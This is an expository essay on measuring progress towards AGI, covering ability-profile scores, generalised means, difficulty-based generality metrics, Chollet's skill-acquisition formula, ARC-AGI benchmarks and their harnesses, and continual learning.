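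| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. It gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

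Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score gives totals for only these two models, so 57% describes a model from 2025. Anyone can score a newer model, because the test is a collection of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. This also makes the test harder to memorise, but graders have to judge for themselves whether a system can do each task, so two graders may reach different totals.

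Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The choice moderately affects GPT-5's total score, which would fall from 57% to about 51% if long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally.

A more serious doubt is whether a theory of human abilities fits machines. The theory groups narrow abilities because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but a machine's strengths may be grouped differently. Within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 gets full marks for deduction and zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It would be surprising for a person that good at deduction to fail completely at adaptation.

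Some human abilities may tell us little about machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives working memory and processing speed as examples. Without those two, GPT-5 would score 50 out of 80, or about 63%, and GPT-4 would stay at about 28%.

Hendrycks and colleagues list other limits of the score. Its examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, it leaves out physical skills, and full marks would require a mastery that many people with college degrees don't have. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile.

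### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to solve this problem within a single number. The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, which lets strong abilities make up fully for weak ones. Fourati replaces it with the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

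- n is the number of abilities, and the x's are the scores on them.
- p controls compensability. Lower values penalise weak abilities more.
- A tiny floor, which Fourati sets to 0.000001, replaces any score of zero.

At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. At p = 0, it is undefined, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

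Suppose a system scores 90 in one ability and 10 in another. Its arithmetic mean is 50, its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18. For a system that scores 50 in both, all three means are 50.

Fourati's preferred measure, the AUC (area under the curve), averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

Fourati applied it to the ten abilities, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

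| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati defends strictness by arguing that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning, and in many engineered systems the weakest part limits the whole. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the model version. This is weak evidence, because a slightly easier set of puzzles would have produced different percentages without changing anything about GPT-5.

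### Working out GPT-5's geometric mean

The 16% in the middle of the table deserves a closer look, because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. Written as fractions, its current scores multiply to:

$$0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0$$

The true geometric mean is 0%, because one of the ten scores is zero. The published figure is higher because that zero was replaced with a floor of 0.000001. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying this by the floor gives about 0.00000000726, and the tenth root of that is 0.153, or about 15%. The extra point in Fourati's data raises the result to 16%.

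A different floor would have given a different answer.

| Floor, with scores from 0 to 1 | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.00000001 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 39% |

The geometric mean also depends on the scale to which the floor is applied. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, while the appendix uses fractions from 0 to 1 for its geometric means. A floor of 0.000001 on the first scale equals 0.00000001 on the second, and would give a geometric mean of 10%. The published 16% fits a floor of 0.000001 on the second scale.

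No test can show that an ability is exactly zero. A system that would get 3% of a kind of question right has about a 5% chance of getting none right in a test of 100. A tester who sees 0 out of 100 can't rule out a true ability of 3%. A score of 3% for memory storage would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 43%. So the strict rule depends most on the scores that the test measures worst. A tester who wants to use such a rule should add much easier questions for the weakest abilities and choose the floor according to the test's precision.

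The AUC depends less on the floor. If the system with amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe had full marks in the other nine abilities, its arithmetic mean would be 90%, and its AUC would be about 38% with Fourati's floor and 36% with none. But the AUC is still extremely sensitive to whether a score is near zero, since a single zero brings most of the results for negative p close to zero. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. This adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the AUC from 24% to about 55%.

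Dividing abilities more finely also produces more zeros. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of its five parts, only because adaptation, which carries a tenth of the weight, scores zero. People would also score zero on some items in a sufficiently detailed list. Even on the list of ten, a deaf person would score close to zero for auditory processing, and a mean that heavily penalizes low scores would wrongly imply that they have almost no general intelligence.

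A strict rule therefore makes sense only if every ability on the list is essential. It is easier to argue that memory is essential than that hearing is. A tester could reasonably set a minimum score for a few essential abilities and average the scores for the rest.

Fourati also tried the method on 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an AUC of 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. GPT-5.1 had an arithmetic mean of 58%, but scores of 1% on very hard contest mathematics and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens lowered its geometric mean to 40%. Neither result is comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because the tasks are different. As Fourati warns, such a percentage measures progress towards AGI only if the tasks cover all the essential abilities, and these 17 don't test long-term memory.

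### Plotting success against difficulty

An average score counts a failure on an easy question the same as a failure on a hard one. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue that this confuses the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do with how consistently it does the tasks below that difficulty, and that we should measure the two separately. The agents they consider include people, other animals and AI systems.

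Psychologists' usual measure of general intelligence, g, doesn't measure how general a single individual is. In the early 20th century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a common factor, called g. This factor describes differences within a population, and it is hard to say what the relevant population would be for an AI.

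Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate against difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi_j = \int_0^{\infty} \psi_j(h) \, dh$$

Here ψ is the share of tasks of difficulty h that agent j gets right. Suppose one agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while another succeeds at half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 and none beyond that. Both have a capability of 5, but the first is more general because it has no gaps below its limit. Generality is measured as the reciprocal of the curve's spread, so it is highest for an agent whose success rate falls in one steep drop.

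Their main example shows how much difficulty matters. Two agents each get 15 of 24 questions right across six tasks. The first gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. A tester who looks only at the variation between tasks would call the first agent more general. A tester who also plots the results against difficulty would call the second more general, because it does consistently well on the easy questions and its results drop sharply on the harder ones. The first agent makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and fails every question in one subject.

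High capability and high generality don't always go together. On 25 letter-series problems, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. On a set of simple learning tasks, people and programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rarely found signs that generality stops growing as groups become more capable, although some psychologists would expect it to.

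The method needs a measure of difficulty, and the choice of measure can determine the result. A tester can estimate difficulty from the task itself, such as its length or the memory it requires, or from how many other test-takers fail it. If those test-takers are people, a calculator will look erratic, because it does long multiplications that people find very hard but fails at conversations they find easy.

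The metric's generality score measures how few gaps an agent has within a set of tasks, which is not quite breadth as most people understand it. The letter-series program could have had perfect generality on that test without being able to do anything except letter series. The set of tasks therefore still has to be broad for a high score to show breadth.

### Eighteen scales of difficulty

Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later applied the same idea to language models with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They replaced the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, where a question makes no such demand, to 5 and above.

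A written guide describes each level with examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, use the guide to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with their consensus, where 1 would be perfect.

They then ran 15 models on the questions and fitted a curve for each model on each scale:

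$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

- d is the level of demand.
- a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time.
- k is how steeply success falls as demand rises.

Each level on a scale was tested using only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. Measured this way, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

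Ability in this sense depends less than an average score does on how many hard questions a benchmark happens to contain. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The 18 abilities also let a tester consider compensability task by task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would expect the model to fail, because its second ability is too low and its strong third ability doesn't help. On another task, the weak ability might not matter. A tester can therefore measure breadth as the share of tasks people care about that lie within the model's abilities, instead of choosing one exponent for everything. This share is easier to interpret than an AUC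 of 24%.

This depends on whether the scales predict success. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program rated a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% for guessing. The result was 84% for questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks the program had not seen, and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions directly from the text scored 79% on unseen tasks. The scales evidently help predict success, but 75% still leaves considerable room for error on new kinds of tasks, which matter for a claim of generality.

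The profiles also show that larger models know more, and that models trained to reason step by step do better at logic and mathematics. The reasoning models also do better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

The same method can identify benchmarks that don't test what they should. A Chinese civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on many other abilities, so a low score doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Several tests of reasoning about time consist almost entirely of easy questions.

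The first version of ADeLe contains only text questions, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) still describes that version. ADeLe also has few questions hard enough for strong models. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, got 84% of the questions right and often succeeded even at level 5, so some of its estimated abilities lie beyond the levels the questions cover. Testers would need to add harder questions to measure current models well.

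### Comparing systems without a total

Bennett considers system A more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and at least one more, so the comparison doesn't require adding up scores. A task here includes the means of achieving it, so a system that needs too much data or energy doesn't complete it.

Bennett distrusts other measures for several reasons. Comparing machines with people is intuitive but hard to quantify, and it puts humans at the centre. The same program can also score differently on different hardware, or when a different person decides whether the result is good enough. Anyone who reports a score should at least say how they ran the system and who graded it.

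The ordering needs no weights, exponent or floor, but it often can't rank two systems. It can't rank Gemini 3 Pro above GPT-5.1 on the 17 benchmarks that Fourati used. Gemini scores higher on 16 of them, often by a wide margin, but on the programming test SWE-bench Verified it scores 76.2% and GPT-5.1 scores 76.3%. A tester would do better to ignore differences too small to be reliable.

When the ordering ranks one system above another, no choice of weights, exponent or pass mark can reverse the result. It ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4 on the ten abilities of the AGI Score, because GPT-5 scores higher on seven and the same on three. GPT-5 is therefore broader than GPT-4 under all of these rules, but the claim that it is 57% of the way to AGI depends on which rule is chosen.

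## Testing whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar skill

A high score, even on a broad set of tasks, doesn't show that a system can learn. Developers can raise the score on almost any fixed task by adding training data or building in more knowledge, which Chollet calls buying skill.

Skill is better evidence of an ability to learn in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and anyone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program may owe its strength to its engineers. This is Chollet's answer to the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a computer masters something new. The critics have a point, because the people who wrote the program did much of the thinking. On this view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to pick up new skills across a broad range.

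### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. To make this definition precise, he distinguishes a learner from the program it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and a network trained for one game is its product. Although the network has the skill, only the training procedure can be intelligent in Chollet's sense.

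In each task, the learner goes through a curriculum of situations, responses and feedback, and then produces a finished program that has to cope with new situations. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

$$\text{Intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

- Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the standard the program has to reach.
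- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner contains before it starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the learner receives during the curriculum, as a share of the solution.
- GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing when you combine what the learner started with and the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

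"The solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough. If it is 1,000 bits long and the learner starts with 200 of those bits, P is 0.2. The full formula also averages over the curricula a learner might go through, counting as zero any curriculum that doesn't bring the learner up to standard. Chollet's text describes GD as the part of the solution that the training program explains, but the formula gives the part that the training program leaves unexplained.

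Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line that a program must label true or false. The training data has two points, −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task is difficult in Chollet's sense because the shortest rule that fits the training data fails on new points.

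Suppose two learners reach the same standard at a game after the same amount of experience, 0.3. A beginner starts with 20% of the solution and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A veteran starts with 60% and faces a difficulty of 0.1, because it already contains most of what the training leaves out. Its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. The beginner's result therefore counts about seven times as much as the veteran's.

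A chess program whose engineers built in everything it needs would score close to zero. It needs no experience, but its priors are close to 1 and it has nothing left to generalise.

### The terms nobody can measure

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the length of a shortest program, which no general method can find. A tester could estimate this length for a small puzzle, but not for most of what people ask of a large language model. For example, nobody can write down the shortest program for drafting a good contract, or work out what share of it a model's weights contain.

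It is also unclear where a model's priors end and its experience begins. If experience is counted from the start of training, it includes all the text the model trained on. If it is counted from the start of a user's conversation, that text is part of the priors. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so the text lowers the model's score either way, but only as far as it is relevant to the task. For example, training on all of Shakespeare would barely lower a model's score on a puzzle game.

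Testers can measure the skill a system reaches and how much practice it had on the new task. They also choose the value of each task and the standard to be met. They can't measure priors, the knowledge a system has before it practices, so Chollet proposes limiting them. A fair test would assume only Core Knowledge, which some psychologists think people are born with. It consists of expecting objects to hold together and persist, expecting some things to act with goals, and having a basic grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. In principle, a large vocabulary or a law degree would give no advantage on such a test.

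Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and accepts that other definitions of intelligence may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for judging self-learning, which is only one of the three criteria.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

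Chollet published the first version of the ARC-AGI test in 2019, along with the theory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. On average, people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

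These figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests and an annual competition. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved little on the puzzles for years, even as they got better at most other things. The top competition score rose to 53.5% in 2024, helped by test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that models that reason step by step before answering could do much better than earlier ones.

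AI systems nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition, where programs have to run offline, solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles.

ARC Prize attributes part of this progress to real reasoning and part to a new kind of shortcut. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, repeating this millions of times. If the hidden test puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, the model hardly needs to work out anything new to solve them, so the test is contaminated even though none of its questions leaked.

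There is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize reports that, while solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, the model labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the testers' instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The evidence doesn't show how much the training data helped. It also doesn't show that Google trained on the puzzles deliberately, since the public ones are easy to find online.

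### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with short video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. It has to work out what the controls do and how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The designers set the goal in advance, so the player discovers it but doesn't choose it.

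The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program that solved two of them could be at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also simulated random play and aimed for levels that it would beat at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they made allowances for tutorials.

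There are 135 games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

ARC Prize measured human performance by having 486 members of the public in San Francisco try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and only one attempt, which usually lasted several minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

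### Scoring a game by hand

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline for the fourth level of a game is 40 actions and a system takes 50, it scores (40/50)², or 0.64. Squaring penalizes inefficiency heavily, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01.

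Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. The table shows a system's score for a whole game in which it fails the last level.

| Level | Baseline | System's actions | Level score | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 7.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 17.1 |
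| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| **Game** | | | | **43.1** |

This system could not have scored more than 66.7, however efficient it was, because a game's score can't exceed the weight of the levels completed. The overall result is the average over all games. The formula in the technical report also squares the 1.15, which would allow a level to score up to 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the limit as 1.15.

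The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the baseline depend too much on luck, because a player with no instructions may happen to guess right early on.

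ARC Prize announced the test by contrasting people, who can solve 100% of the games, with AI systems that scored below 1%. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. The comparison was misleading because the 100% means that at least two people in ten finished each game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

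That still left an enormous gap at launch. momom2 also complains that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of matching the best human. This is less convincing, because the baseline is now a middling player among those who finished, and a system can earn partial credit if it is somewhat slower. But the cap hides most of any superhuman efficiency.

The number of actions is a rough measure of experience in Chollet's formula. It leaves out what the system learned before the game began and the thinking it does between moves. One run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A system can therefore use fewer actions than people but cost much more.

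### The results from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

The table separates two ways of running the test. They differ in the harness, the software that gives a model its inputs, tools and memory.

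| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reported Claude Fable 5.2's standard score in December. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its list of results which harness produced the 97.7%, but it was presumably an adapted one, since 97.7% is so far above the standard score.

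In *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report published in January 2026, the organisers hoped that the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. They expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. But on the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

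Smaller systems have also made progress. The competition's entries run offline with limited computing power, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics card. The entry tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Its weights are not trained on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its context and files.

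### What the adapted harness preserves

A language model has no memory of earlier requests beyond what the harness sends back to it. Every move in ARC-AGI-3 is a separate request, so the harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can use.

The standard harness sends back the model's visible replies, where the model can leave itself notes, but discards the long private reasoning that most leading models do before they reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to interpret each game afresh at every move. At the time, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

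The adapted harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces the older material with a summary (compaction). With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output was about a sixth as long.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. Users can choose how much private reasoning it does. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, but on the standard one its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Turning private reasoning off gave 35.2% on the standard harness, twice the score at the "low" setting. This is likely because the model then did its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

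The model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% with the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gap. It comes mostly from whether the model can use its earlier reasoning. Neither score measures the model alone, because a model can't play without a harness.

The adapted score is fairer for a comparison with people. Human testers remembered their thoughts between moves, and nobody would expect them to play well if they forgot everything they hadn't written down. The adapted score also better reflects the performance customers get, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. The standard score is useful for comparing developers because every model is tested through the same interface. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface too, and it now publishes both scores.

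The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 on the adapted one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features but scored only 38.3%, on the easier public games. The harness was necessary to score 99.9%, but a weaker model could not have reached that score with it.

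A harness can also contain knowledge of the task, which is a more serious problem for a test of learning. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the skill in the first game came from the researchers. A harness that only keeps the model's own reasoning gives it no such hints, so a tester should check what a harness contains as well as how much it raises the score.

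### What a perfect score would prove

ARC Prize warned at launch that saturating the test would not prove that a system was an AGI. After GPT-6 Astra's results, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Unlike most real tasks, the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and each have a fixed goal.

This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A perfect score shows that a system can quickly learn unfamiliar games of this type. Learning to cook or to manage a team would be a large step beyond that. The score also does not show whether the system can still play a game once its record of that game is gone. A fourth version of the test, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

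### Whether broad training can pass for learning

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still deny that the models learned much during the test. Developers could generate millions of small games and train on them, as ARC Prize believes happened with the puzzles. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Even without deliberate preparation, training on much of the internet exposes a model to descriptions of thousands of games. The model may therefore be recognising a mixture of old games when it appears to work out a new one.

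The technical report makes a broader version of this argument. It claims that current models' ability to reason is tied to subjects they know a lot about and where their answers can be checked automatically, such as programming, while human reasoning is not limited by knowledge in this way. The claim about humans seems exaggerated, since doctors reason better about illnesses than about engines, but people seem to need far less material to get started in a new subject.

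One could reply that only performance on new tasks matters. Human players also bring years of experience with objects, puzzles and probably other video games, and we still say that they learned the new game. If a system does well at tasks that nobody prepared it for, its users have little reason to care whether it learned in some deeper sense. And if its training is so broad that nothing they ask of it is unfamiliar, whether it can learn new skills makes no practical difference to them.

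The reply works only if the tasks are new, and some results suggest that skill gained by training on one kind of task can look like a general ability. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Part of the difference may be due to the harness, but anyone who took the puzzle scores as proof of a general ability to learn would have greatly overestimated how well the models would do on the games.

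The evidence for learning is stronger with GPT-6 Astra, because testers could follow some of its work. In one trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code while it played a maze game. It began with a program for finding routes, added combat rules when it met guards, and then modelled the patrols moving around the maze. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Prior knowledge of mazes must have helped, but a memorised solution would not have needed these corrections.

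There is also evidence from outside the tests. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the period the model's training data covers. But the game is a sequel, so the model may have known a good deal about its predecessor. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026, is a better example of a new result, because no training data could have contained it. But Claude's training covered a great deal of mathematics, so the proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do in a familiar subject than of how fast it can pick up an unfamiliar one.

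The reply is correct when the claim is only that a system can handle unfamiliar tasks, and the tester's job is then to make sure the tasks are unfamiliar. The objection still holds against the claim that a system learns as efficiently as a person, because that comparison requires a measure of priors and nobody has one. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did, but it may have started with much more of the solution.

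Testers can make the tasks less and less like anything in the public record and compare models with people on each new set, as they do to detect contamination. If a system relies mainly on having seen similar tasks in training, its scores should fall sharply at some point. A system that learns should need more actions as the tasks become stranger but still complete them.

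## Testing whether what is learned lasts

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of a game, but not whether it could still play the game the next day. ARC Prize uses the term "continual learning" for carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. Researchers usually use it for the harder task of adding new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones. The levels of a game are played in a single session, so the model's record of the early levels can still be in its context when it reaches the later ones. After the session, only what is in the model's weights or in notes outside it remains.

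### Where a system can keep a skill

Suppose a company teaches an AI system its rules for approving expenses. The system can store these rules in its context, in external notes or a database, or in its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each.

| Place | Outlasts the session | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | No | Takes up limited space and slows down answers | The model overlooks details in a long record, and summaries lose some of them for good |
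| Notes or database | Yes | Writing, sorting and searching the notes | The search misses the right note, or finds one that is false or out of date |
| Weights | Yes | Further training | New training damages old skills, and mistakes are hard to find and undo |

The context is the quickest option, since the model can apply the rules as soon as it has read them. Notes last longer, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But a note in the database is useless if the search ranks it too low for the model ever to see it, a failure known as functional forgetting. A skill in the weights needs no search and may extend to cases that the training examples didn't cover. However, removing a single expense rule from the weights when the company changes its policy is very hard.

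### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Ordinary training on a new task changes those weights without protecting earlier skills, so the network can lose them. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used handwritten digits to measure whether a network retains what it learns. They gave a small network 20 tasks, each with 1,000 examples of digits rotated by a particular angle. The table shows the network's average accuracy on all 20 tasks after training.

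| How the network trained | One pass through the examples | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed together | 83% | 89% |
| One task after another | 53% | 43% |
| One after another, using their method | 86% | 89% |

The network could learn all 20 tasks, since it reached 89% accuracy when they were mixed together. When it learned them in sequence, training longer on each task lowered the final accuracy because it erased more of what the network had learned from earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato propose a method that keeps some examples from every earlier task. If a change to the weights would increase the error on those examples, the method makes the closest change that wouldn't.

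Large language models have the same problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that further training can weaken a model's reasoning and reading comprehension, and that even correcting a fact can damage unrelated abilities. Developers avoid this by freezing the weights, but the model then can't store anything new in them.

### Measuring what a system keeps and what it loses

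Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also proposed three measures that are now standard. After each task, the tester checks the system's accuracy on every task, including those it hasn't reached yet.

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

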